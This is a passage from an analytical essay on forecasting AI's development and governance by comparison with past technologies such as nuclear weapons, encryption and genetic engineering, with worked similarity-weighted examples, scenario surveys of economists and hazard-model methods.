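Even the share of people using AI depends on what counts as use. Bick and colleagues found that 27 percent of employed people used generative AI at work after two years, close to the 25 percent who used computers three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and only 5 percent for computers. People had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, whereas many AI products are free. AI's high share of users therefore partly reflects how little it costs to try.

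Use is also often light. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 percent of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or roughly 15 percent of all people, used it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that at least half of workers use it in only 40 percent of occupations.

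David's figure for electricity measured how much of the work the technology did. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts that share at between 1 and 7 percent in late 2024, a range that includes electricity's 5 percent of factory power in 1899. The match is loose, because an hour of assisted work is not equivalent to a unit of motor capacity. Still, a coder could match AI in late 2024 to the internet around 2000 by counting users, or to electricity in 1899 by counting hours of use.

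Measurements of the same period can be revised. The journal version also raises the share of people using AI in late 2024 from nearly 40 percent in the working paper to 45 percent, and it reports that AI spread faster than the personal computer at work, whereas the working paper said it spread as fast. A stage match based on the working paper's figures would have needed redoing.

The best measure for matching AI to a point in a past technology's history is probably the one most closely tied to what causes the outcome being forecast. For a forecast of when AI will raise productivity, hours of use and the reorganization of work matter more than how many people have tried a chatbot. For a forecast of public pressure for regulation, the number of people who have used AI may be the better guide.

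### Nobody knows how far along AI is

A more serious difficulty is that a technology's stage depends on where its development ends, and nobody has seen the end of AI's. Historians can call 1900 an early year for electric factories because they know how far electrification had gone by 1929. In 1990, David had to assume that most of the effects of computers were still to come.

If AI changes little and people keep using it mainly as an assistant, 62 percent adoption could mean that most of its spread is over. The internet of the early 2000s would then be a fair match. If AI goes on to do most human work, today's chatbots may be closer to the first electric lamps, a popular early product that gave little idea of how electric motors would change factories. Both accounts fit the adoption figures. Choosing between them requires a forecast of AI, which the historical comparison was supposed to help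 provide.

A coder can leave the question open by doing the match separately for each account and keeping the results apart. The kind of AI being forecast also narrows the choice. A coder should compare deployed systems, which have millions of users, with technologies that were already on sale, and transformative AI with a technology that people expected but had not yet built, such as the atomic bomb before 1945.

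Some researchers match technologies by how uncertain people were about them. A study excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* looks at nuclear technology mainly from 1943 to 1951, because policymakers then were arguing about a powerful technology whose effects they could not yet judge. This seems a sensible match for a forecast about early attempts at international control, but the study also lists ways the match fails. Nuclear technology then had unclear economic value and operated in only a few places, while AI is already in commercial use around the world. Hatz found that scholars have changed which nuclear period they prefer as AI has developed.

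That mismatch would remain whatever year the study had chosen, because technologies don't pass through the same stages in the same order. Nuclear technology was a weapon before it was a source of electricity, and governments used encryption before businesses did. Modern AI spread mainly through commercial products, while military use developed alongside. A year that matches AI on commercial use may therefore be a poor match on military use, and a coder may have to decide which attribute matters most for the question.

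### When hindsight gets into the codings

Coding controllability can be circular, just as scoring destructive potential by later deaths is. Vermeer answers "yes" on whether nuclear technology has controllable assets, and the materials a bomb needs give that answer a good physical basis. But people may also call nuclear technology controllable because efforts to control it largely worked.

People at the time disagreed about how controllable nuclear weapons technology was. Vermeer reports that after 1945 some American policymakers expected the United States to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. In 1946 Congress passed a law that put fissionable material under government ownership and restricted sharing information with other countries. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949.

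By the 1960s the mood had reversed. While running for president in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five had tested a bomb by then. As president he predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have.

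A coder who trusted the believers in a monopoly would have given nuclear weapons a high value for controllability in 1946, while one who trusted Kennedy in the early 1960s would have given them a low value. The value is high again today, but for a different reason, because the monopoly failed and much of the control came from later treaties, alliances and inspections. The need for uranium or plutonium stayed the same throughout, and the main change was in people's knowledge of who could obtain them and what governments would do about it.

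Kennedy's forecast may have been reasonable. Fear of this spread led governments to negotiate limits, and without those limits the number might have been much higher. He could have been right about the technology and wrong only about how governments would respond, which is a reason not to correct his low value just because the prediction failed.

The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology is another outcome that can look like a property. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that states negotiated this line over many years, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. A coder who follows the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI lacks one, and so scores nuclear technology high for separable uses and AI low,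 is comparing the result of decades of diplomacy with a technology that has hardly been through any.

Vermeer's table shows why it is hard to tell afterwards whether knowing the outcomes influenced the coding. Nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering as of Asilomar are all coded "yes" for controllable physical assets, and Vermeer judges the governance of all three at least mostly successful. Encryption has the only "no", and its governance failed. Physical assets may really have made the difference, since software is easy to copy. But the four cases would look the same if a coder had unconsciously worked backwards from the results. The internet and encryption both run on computer hardware, so someone who didn't know what happened to export controls on encryption might have coded them more alike.

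Coders can avoid this problem by coding narrower facts that they can date. A coder asked "Can governments control it?" may answer based on what happened later. "How many plants in 1950 could produce enough material for a bomb?" can be answered without relying on the outcome, and the same kind of question applies to AI chips in 2026. If a value is based on what leaders believed at the time, its range needs to be wide enough to include both Kennedy's view and that of the people who had expected a monopoly.

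Documents from the time can also be wrong, because the people who wrote them didn't always know what others were doing. Five Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and joined its consensus, while their government was starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Coding the research as "not dual use" in 1975 would fairly reflect how most participants saw it, but would misdescribe what states were already doing with it.

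## How much does the choice of target or date change a forecast?

Even after a forecaster has settled the codings and dates of the past cases, the values in AI's own row can still change the forecast a lot. The following example uses simplified numbers, and its percentages are not real forecasts. The question is whether restrictions on AI will hold for a decade, meaning that for ten years they do most of what the people who imposed them wanted.

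The four attributes come from Vermeer's table: risk, dual use, barriers to entry and controllable assets. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0, and the internet's falling barriers as 0.5. The last column is a judgment based on each technology's history, since Vermeer's table has no such column.

| Past case | Risk | Dual use | Barriers | Assets | Did restrictions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
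| Internet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Encryption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

### Four rows for AI

A coder could describe AI in at least four ways. The 2017-style row follows Allen and Chan, who thought AI was cheap and left few physical traces. Its risk value is 0.5 because their report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2017), called an existential threat from superintelligence "speculative but plausible". The row for current frontier systems has high barriers, and its assets value is 0.5 because governments can find data centres but not copies of a finished model. The other two rows describe transformative AI, which is cheap to copy in one and needs vast computing power in the other.

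Each cell below gives the distance between AI and the past case, followed by the similarity weight under the halving rule.

| Row for AI (risk, dual use, barriers, assets) | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Chance that restrictions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-style (0.5, 1, 0, 0) | 2.5; 0.18 | 2.0; 0.25 | 0.5; 0.71 | 2.5; 0.18 | 27% |
| Current frontier (1, 1, 1, 0.5) | 0.5; 0.71 | 2.0; 0.25 | 1.5; 0.35 | 2.5; 0.18 | 59% |
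| Transformative, cheap to copy (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0; 0.25 | 2.5; 0.18 | 0; 1.00 | 2.0; 0.25 | 30% |
| Transformative, vast computing (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0; 1.00 | 1.5; 0.35 | 2.0; 0.25 | 2.0; 0.25 | 67% |

For the frontier row, the two cases where restrictions held have weights of 0.707 and 0.177, which add up to 0.884. That is 59 percent of the total of all four weights, 1.487.

With equal weights the answer would be 50 percent, since restrictions held in two of the four cases. Any row of values between 0 and 1 would give an answer between about 23 and 77 percent with this table. The four rows therefore cover most of the possible range, and each describes AI in a way that a sensible person might.

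### Separating the date from the target

The rise from 27 to 59 percent may reflect a change of target as well as nine years of progress. The 2017-style row is about software that a small team could use, while the current row is about the most capable models.

In 2017 the choice of target made little difference, because building a frontier model still cost little and both targets would have scored low on barriers. By 2026 the two targets had diverged. A coder describing the models that anyone can download in 2026 might reasonably enter high risk, dual use, low barriers and no controllable assets, or (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives a forecast of 30 percent.

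Moving the date from 2017 to 2026 adds 32 points to the forecast if the target is the frontier, but only 3 points if the target is AI that anyone can obtain. The choice of target hardly mattered in 2017 but changes the forecast by 29 points in 2026. A forecaster who reports only that "AI's codings changed" leaves out how much the effect depends on the target.

The row for downloadable models is also identical to the row for transformative AI that is cheap to copy, so the formula gives both the same forecast, although one describes existing products and the other a system that might reshape the world economy. None of the four attributes measures how capable the system is, except for a risk score that is already at its maximum. The table therefore leaves out any extra effort people might make to keep or escape restrictions on a more powerful system.

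Allen and Chan's expectations were closer to the low forecasts. In their Belfer Center report, they concluded that outright bans on AI in national security were unrealistic. This agreement only weakly supports the 27 percent figure, because the codings also came from their view of the technology.

### Which attributes matter

Dual use has the same value in all four AI rows, so it causes none of the differences between their forecasts. It does affect every forecast, because it halves the weight of genetic engineering, the only past case coded as not dual use. Raising risk from 0.5 to 1 turns the 2017-style row into the cheap transformative row and only moves the forecast from 27 to 30 percent.

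Nearly all the rest comes from barriers and assets. The forecast in the cheap transformative row is 30 percent. Raising only barriers from 0 to 1 lifts it to 48 percent, raising only assets lifts it to 54 percent, and raising both gives the 67 percent in the last row. Assets have the larger effect because encryption is the only past case without them, and its restrictions failed. High barriers mostly shift weight from encryption to nuclear technology.

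The 0.5 for assets in the frontier row doesn't affect the forecast, because every past case scores either 0 or 1 on that attribute and 0.5 is equally far from all of them. A coder who enters 0.5 to mean "partly controllable" has in effect left the attribute out. The forecast would still be 59 percent if assets were given twice the weight of any other attribute. If hardware controls stopped working, the value would fall to 0 and the forecast to 48 percent.

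### Recoding the past

Genetic engineering counts as "not dual use" in 1975, but at later dates it arguably is dual use. Changing that cell to 1 cuts genetic engineering's distance from frontier AI from 2.5 to 1.5 and doubles its weight, which raises the frontier forecast from 59 to 64 percent. The change affects the low forecasts more, raising the 2017-style row from 27 to 36 percent and the cheap transformative row from 30 to 39 percent.

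These changes are moderate, but changing the outcome column can affect the forecasts much more. American export controls on encryption stayed in force for about two decades, although Vermeer notes that motivated users could still get strong encryption. If "hold" meant staying legally in force, encryption would become a "yes". The forecast for cheap transformative AI would then rise from 30 to 89 percent, while the forecast for the version that needs vast computing would rise only from 67 to 81 percent, so the easily copied system would look easier to restrict.

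The nuclear case counts as a "yes" only if the forecaster starts from the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Starting instead from the failed American attempt at a monopoly in 1946, and recording that as a "no", cuts the frontier forecast from 59 to 12 percent. The date chosen for a single past case can therefore change a forecast by more than the difference between any two of the AI rows.

Genetic engineering is also open to dispute. According to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, scientists called for a temporary ban on two types of experiments in 1974 and partly lifted it at Asilomar the following year. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines that replaced the ban through the late 1970s and early 1980s, as scientists came to understand the risks better. Relaxing a rule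 because the danger proved smaller is hardly a failure, but the original restriction did not last ten years. Counting genetic engineering as a "no" would lower the frontier forecast to 48 percent.

The internet fits the question worst, because the American government deliberately imposed few restrictions on it. Leaving out the internet raises the frontier forecast to 71 percent.

### Why four cases cannot settle the weights

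The example assumes that all four attributes are equally important. In *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) test attribute weights by predicting each past case from the others. The best weights minimize the average squared error plus a small penalty for each attribute used.

The illustration does badly on this test, with all four predictions on the wrong side of 50 percent. Predicting each case from the other three, with equal attribute weights, gives nuclear restrictions a 29 percent chance of holding and genetic engineering restrictions a 37 percent chance, but both held. It gives internet restrictions 75 percent and encryption restrictions 74 percent, but neither held.

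The test is partly unfair because the table is so small. Removing a success leaves one success among the three remaining cases, while removing a failure leaves two, so a plain base rate would predict a 33 percent chance of success for each success and 67 percent for each failure. The similarity weights still do slightly worse, with an average squared error of 0.50 compared with 0.44 for the base rate. Argenziano and Gilboa give a more extreme example, a record of two cases with opposite outcomes. Each can be predicted only from the other, so both predictions are completely wrong however many attributes one collects.

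Reweighting the attributes doesn't solve the problem, because on every attribute encryption is at least as far from the internet as nuclear technology is. With any weights, nuclear technology will count at least as much as encryption in predicting the internet, so the prediction can't fall below 50 percent.

The test also fails to separate attribute weights that lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who ignores every attribute has an average squared error of 0.444 on the four past cases, and one who counts only risk and assets, equally, has 0.445, so the record offers almost no reason to prefer either. Yet the first gives both kinds of transformative AI a 50 percent chance of lasting restrictions, while the second gives the cheap version 44 percent and the version that needs vast computing 67 percent.

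A few more cases might not help much, because researchers can add attributes faster than new technologies appear. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that when attributes greatly outnumber cases, even in a fairly large record, there will very probably be different sets of attributes that fit about equally well. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the best fit. Argenziano and Gilboa contrast predicting when water boils, where anyone can run more experiments and few variables matter, with predicting whether a revolution will succeed, where cases are few and historians keep proposing new variables. Predicting restrictions on technology is much more like predicting revolutions, so two careful forecasters with the same table can reasonably disagree about which attributes matter.

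The rate at which weights fall with distance is another free choice. If weights fell to a quarter instead of a half with each unit of distance, the forecasts for the two kinds of transformative AI would be 11 and 85 percent. If they halved only every two units, the forecasts would be 41 and 58 percent. Restrictions are more likely to hold on AI that needs vast computing power under both rules, but the gap is 74 percentage points under the first and 17 under the second. With these past cases and outcomes, the ordering is more trustworthy than the percentages.

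### Freitas-Groff's two figures

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years vary widely with the historical comparison used. The record of current AI systems gave a weighted average of about 0.07 percent, while the arrival of more intelligent species gave 6.7 percent, more than ninety times as much. Because of how Freitas-Groff built the two figures, they don't simply show that describing AI as it is gives a low risk and describing it as superhuman gives a high one.

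The lower figure is based on a public database of AI incidents going back to 1982. Freitas-Groff counted victims in three ways: people killed directly, people killed directly or indirectly, and people killed or repressed. Fitting four statistical curves to each count gave twelve estimates of the yearly chance that AI kills eight billion people. Nine were zero. The other three ranged from about 0.002 to 0.010 percent and all came from the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an event shrinks only slowly as its size grows. The twelve estimates average 0.00144 percent a year, or about 0.07 percent over fifty years.

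The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Using only the Pareto estimates would have quadrupled it to 0.29 percent, and using only the other estimates would have given zero. Freitas-Groff warns that none of the curves passed a test of fit, and calls extrapolating to eight billion deaths an attempt to "fit a square peg into a round hole", because the database contained at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and by most reasonable counts fewer than ten.

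The higher figure starts from the animals that died out after humans appeared. About half of very large animal species, or megafauna, went extinct soon after people arrived. Other measures include the 16 percent of all mammal species that may disappear within a century. But Freitas-Groff knew of no other intelligent species whose arrival had caused widespread extinction, so some of the estimates divide the human damage across a larger group of species. Dividing 50 percent by the eight great ape species gives about 6 percent, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent. The average also includes invasive mammals, which are not always cleverer than the local animals but bring abilities new to the ecosystem. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

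To turn this into a fifty-year figure, Freitas-Groff had to assume how fast a superhuman AI would act. Humans did almost no such damage in their first fifty calendar years, but if time is measured in computation instead, an AI might get through the equivalent of human history in that period. Giving some weight to each measure lowers the average from 8.9 percent over a species' whole existence to 6.7 percent over fifty years. These numbers come from the document's summary, but its detailed section gives 8.2 percent for the fifty-year figure.

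Freitas-Groff calls the work non-academic and admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the models. Freitas-Groff gives the species comparison the most weight of any reference class and treats current AI systems as uninformative about extinction. Freitas-Groff expects the lower figure to be too low, since future systems will probably be more powerful, and leans slightly toward thinking the higher one is too low as well. One reason the risk could be lower is that humans may get to design the AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over the design of humans.

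### Why the gap is not the effect of the target

Both of Freitas-Groff's figures are estimates for superhuman AI. Current systems and mammoths both serve as evidence about that target, so moving from one figure to the other changes the reference class but not what is being forecast. The figures differ in almost everything else, including whether the victims are people or animals and whether the method is curve fitting or counting extinct species. In the illustration about restrictions, by contrast, AI's row changed while the past cases, outcomes and formula stayed fixed.

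Estimates also vary widely within each reference class. Using all primates instead of humans alone changes the megafauna estimate 450-fold, which is more than the gap between the two headline figures. Changing the unit matters just as much for current AI. Freitas-Groff's average chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.0001 percent for a single AI invention, hundreds of times lower than the fifty-year figure from the same database. Freitas-Groff attributes the mismatch between the yearly and per-system estimates mainly to a fluke in how the curves fit.

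Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of the world's resources that superhuman AI would come to control, and here the order of the two methods' estimates reverses. Extrapolating from existing automation gave AI between 34 and 69 percent of the economy within fifty years, while the species comparison gave it an average of 6 percent of resources. This suggests that looking at present AI does not always make the future seem tamer.

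How a forecaster codes AI could still change the species figure. Freitas-Groff points out that 62 to 80 percent of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them for much longer. A forecaster could make suddenness of arrival an attribute and code both AI and the continents on it. Someone who expects transformative AI to appear within a few months would give more weight to Australia, and someone who expects decades of gradual improvement would give more to Africa. Their forecasts would differ because they described AI differently.

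## How can a forecast use a coding that is expected to change?

A forecaster working in 2026 on a question about 2035 knows that some of the values coded for AI will have changed by then, and has to account for this in the forecast. The forecaster can enter a range for a value instead of a single number, make separate forecasts for different possible futures, let the value change from year to year within the forecast, or repeat the forecast on fixed dates with the values that hold then. The last two approaches come from medicine, where researchers follow large numbers of patients whose condition changes between check-ups.

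### Giving a value a distribution

The smallest change is to replace a single score with a probability distribution over the scores possible on the date that matters. In the restrictions example, frontier AI scored 0.5 for controllable assets. Suppose governments will make their decisions in 2030, and the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that the score will be 0 by then, a 40 percent chance that it will still be 0.5, and a 30 percent chance that it will be 1. With the rest of the row unchanged, the formula gives 48, 59 and 67 percent for those scores, and the average weighted by their chances is 58 percent.

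That is almost the same as the 59 percent from the single value, but the forecaster now knows that learning the true value would move the forecast by about ten points in either direction. The spread from 48 to 67 percent covers doubt about only one attribute and leaves out doubt about the past cases and the formula, which can matter more.

A distribution requires evidence about where the attribute is heading. Forecasters can extrapolate cost from years of prices, but for destructive potential they have little besides expert opinion, and experts can be badly wrong about the pace of change. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. When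 the survey closed, the best result was just over three hours. If that figure has since doubled every 3.6 months, the same rate as METR's measure for tasks that models complete half the time, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

Other forecasts have missed too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. It seems reasonable to stretch a panel's distribution toward faster change, though 18 months is a short record and the forecasters may all have made the same mistake.

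Giving each attribute its own distribution also leaves out correlations between attributes. If barriers to entry and controllable assets each have even odds of being 0 or 1, and the forecaster draws them independently, half of the probability goes to systems that score high on one and low on the other. A forecaster who thinks that expensive AI will also depend on visible data centres would consider those combinations less likely. The values have to vary together, and the easiest way to ensure this is to write out whole rows.

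### A separate forecast for each scenario

Each scenario gets its own conditional coding, written out as a complete row. The forecaster makes a forecast from each row and then averages the forecasts by the scenarios' probabilities. For the two kinds of transformative AI in the restrictions example, this means:

P(hold) = P(cheap) × P(hold if cheap) + P(vast) × P(hold if vast)

At even odds, that is 0.5 × 29.8 + 0.5 × 67.4, or 49 percent. Averaging the two rows first and making one forecast from the result takes less work but gives a different answer. The table shows both calculations, first with weights that halve and then with weights that fall tenfold for each unit of distance.

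| Calculation | Weights halve | Weights fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if AI is cheap to copy | 30% | 2% |
| Forecast if AI needs vast computing | 67% | 96% |
| Average of the two forecasts | 49% | 49% |
| Forecast from the averaged row | 47% | 46% |

The averaged row has 0.5 for barriers and 0.5 for assets. It describes a moderately expensive system with partly controllable hardware, which the forecaster does not expect in either scenario. The internet, for which restrictions did not hold, also has 0.5 for barriers, so the halving rule gives it 22 percent of the total weight, compared with an average of 15 percent across the two scenarios.

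The forecast doesn't change in a straight line as the codings change, so the forecast for a row of averaged codings may not equal the average of the forecasts. If only one of the scenarios will happen, the chance of the outcome is the average of its chances in each, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a halfway system is possible should add it as a third scenario with its own probability.

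The gap can be much larger than two or three points at other odds. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI will be cheap to copy, and that weights fall tenfold with distance. Averaging the forecasts gives 21 percent, while averaging the rows gives 8 percent. The averaged row is so close to encryption that encryption gets 90 percent of the weight, so the result barely reflects the 20 percent chance of a future in which restrictions almost certainly hold.

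Coding AI as several scenarios requires no more historical data than coding it as a single row, but someone has to assign each scenario a probability, and past technologies provide little evidence for that. The method also fails when the scenarios overlap or, like Vermeer's three, leave out a possible future. Publishing each scenario's forecast beside the average helps readers see how much the forecasts differ, since an average of 49 percent could come from 30 and 67 percent or from 2 and 96 percent.

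### Economic forecasts under three rates of AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios in this way for the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast economic outcomes all things considered, then forecast them again under each of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. They also gave a probability for each level.

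In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described only what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly people would use it.

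Respondents made the conditional forecasts without a similarity formula, but many reasoned from precedent. Economists who expected modest growth despite capable AI most often pointed to slow adoption, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as technologies that took decades to affect productivity.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their median forecasts for annual growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting those forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as their median overall forecast. The two figures agree partly because the researchers asked people to reconsider when their conditional and overall forecasts contradicted each other.

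The economists' median forecasts for mid-century differ more:

| Outcome | Recent value | 2050, all things considered | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The share of adults working or looking for work is forecast to fall under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to demographics and other unrelated trends. The AI professionals expected more growth after rapid progress, 5.3 percent a year by mid-century.

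To measure where the economists' uncertainty came from, the researchers also pooled each economist's range of possible growth rates up to 2030 and split the variance, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.1 percent of the variance. The other 94.9 percent was within scenarios, and most of that came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth. Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario contributed 16.1 percent of the total, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were contributed 0.3 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress.

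The economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. These differences hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A 14 percent chance of one extra point contributes about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to a total variance of about 2.2. This share is close to the 5 percent that the researchers found.

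Someone who expected a much larger effect would get a different split. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues model an extreme case in which growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress meant 15 percent growth, that disagreement alone would shift expected growth by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.13 on the economists' own forecasts. The two rapid futures differ, however, because AI actually does almost half of today's cognitive work in the extreme case, while the survey's scenario only requires that AI be able to do the work.

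Some of the disagreement within a scenario may also be about AI. Two economists could both forecast growth "after rapid progress" while imagining different AI capabilities, and their difference would count as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the written scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

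With this design, forecasters can change the scenario probabilities without surveying everything else again. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a probability of 20 percent instead of 10, but the panel's growth forecasts were similar. Opinion has since moved further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. A forecaster persuaded by this could raise the probability of the rapid scenario to 50 percent, reduce the other two in proportion, and calculate expected growth of 2.8 percent from the economists' existing answers.

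The same revision changes a forecast more when the outcome's probability differs more between scenarios. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent after slow progress and 5 percent after rapid progress. If the chance were 1 percent in every scenario short of rapid progress, raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would nearly double the overall chance, from about 1.6 to 3 percent.

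### Values that change during the forecast period

A scenario row describes AI at one time, but many questions ask whether something will happen at any point in the next ten years, and a value may change halfway through. A *hazard* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. The standard medical model lets it depend on the current value of an attribute:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(b x(t))

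Here h(t) is the hazard in year t, x(t) is the attribute's value in that year, and h₀(t) is the hazard when that value is 0. The number b sets how strongly the attribute affects the hazard. If b is 0, the attribute has no effect, and if b is 0.69, the hazard doubles when x rises from 0 to 1, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

Suppose the event is an international cap on large training runs. While inspectors can't verify compliance, x is 0 and governments have a 2 percent chance of agreeing each year. After the fourth year inspectors can verify it, x becomes 1, and the hazard doubles to 4 percent. The chance of no agreement in ten years is 0.98⁴ × 0.96⁶, or 72 percent, which leaves a 28 percent chance of a cap. A forecaster who froze the first coding would say 18 percent, and one who applied the later coding throughout would say 34 percent. The date of the change matters too. If verification became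 possible only after year eight, the chance would be 22 percent. (Strictly, the formula describes a continuous rate, but with yearly chances this small the difference is minor.)

The arithmetic is easy once the numbers are known. The 2 percent might come from past technologies, as one agreement for every fifty years that a technology went without one. Estimating b is much harder because it requires many past cases in which the attribute changed at known times. Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, note that the estimate is valid only if the attribute's value is known without error for every case whenever an event occurs. To predict, the forecaster also needs the attribute's future values. Calendar date meets these requirements, according to *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and survival data*,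 but ease of monitoring AI falls far short of them.

Mistakes in dating the changes can also bias b. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) warns that errors in building such attributes are among the most common sources of *immortal time bias*. In a study of heart transplants, for example, a patient has to survive the wait to get a new heart. Counting the wait as time with a transplant adds months in which the patient could not have died, which makes transplants look safer than they are.

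The same problem arises in nuclear history. A coder who treats nuclear technology as open to inspection from 1945 records one treaty, the 1968 treaty, in 23 such years. A coder who starts in 1957, when the inspection agency was founded, records one in 11 years, and so estimates a yearly hazard of a treaty under inspection about twice as high.

Forecasters can also work backwards from a panel's dated odds to the yearly hazards they imply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. These odds imply a hazard of about 18 percent a year between 2028 and 2030 and about 16 percent a year from 2030 to 2034. Anyone who expects AI to become much more dangerous in the early 2030s, and governments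 to respond, should probably expect the hazard to rise over those years.

### Refitting on fixed dates

Doctors often can't predict how a patient's blood pressure will change, and a method called *landmarking* lets them avoid having to. The statistician picks a date, keeps only the patients to whom the event being predicted has not yet happened, and uses the values measured on that date to model what happens to them afterwards. At the next date, the statistician repeats the process with new measurements and the remaining patients. Van Houwelingen (2007) advocated this way of updating predictions in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*.

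For the cap on training runs, the landmarks might be the start of 2027, 2029 and 2031. On each date, the forecaster would code AI as it was then and compare it with earlier technologies that still had no such cap at a similar stage. The forecaster would therefore not have to guess in 2027 what AI would look like in 2031.

However, an old value predicts less well than a current one. Putter and van Houwelingen simulated patients who could respond to a treatment at any time, where a response multiplied the hazard of death by 2.7 (a true b of 1.0). When patients responded quickly, landmark models estimated b at about 0.5, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.65. When patients responded slowly, the estimate was about 0.82. The estimates were too low because some patients without a response on the landmark date developed one later, which made the two groups more alike.

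The weaker estimate is the useful one for a new patient, because that patient's condition will probably change about as quickly as earlier patients' did. The same assumption is doubtful for AI. If the past technologies changed over decades, a model fitted to them will treat a value measured in 2027 as accurate for many years, but AI's value may stay accurate for only two. Landmarking therefore avoids an explicit forecast of AI's attributes by implicitly assuming that they will change at the same pace as those of other technologies.

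The alternative is a joint model, which describes the attribute's path and the event together. *Landmarking 2.0* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2021) reports that joint models make better use of the data when they are correct, but may do worse than landmarking when they get the attribute's average path wrong. Forecasters have often misjudged AI's path, which would favour landmarking if there were enough cases to use it.

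Every landmark discards the cases in which the event has already happened. For example, scientists restricted recombinant DNA research almost as soon as it became possible, so a study of first restrictions would lose that case if it set the landmark ten years into each technology's history. With only four cases to start, a forecaster would soon have none left to fit a model to.

### When the outcome changes the attribute

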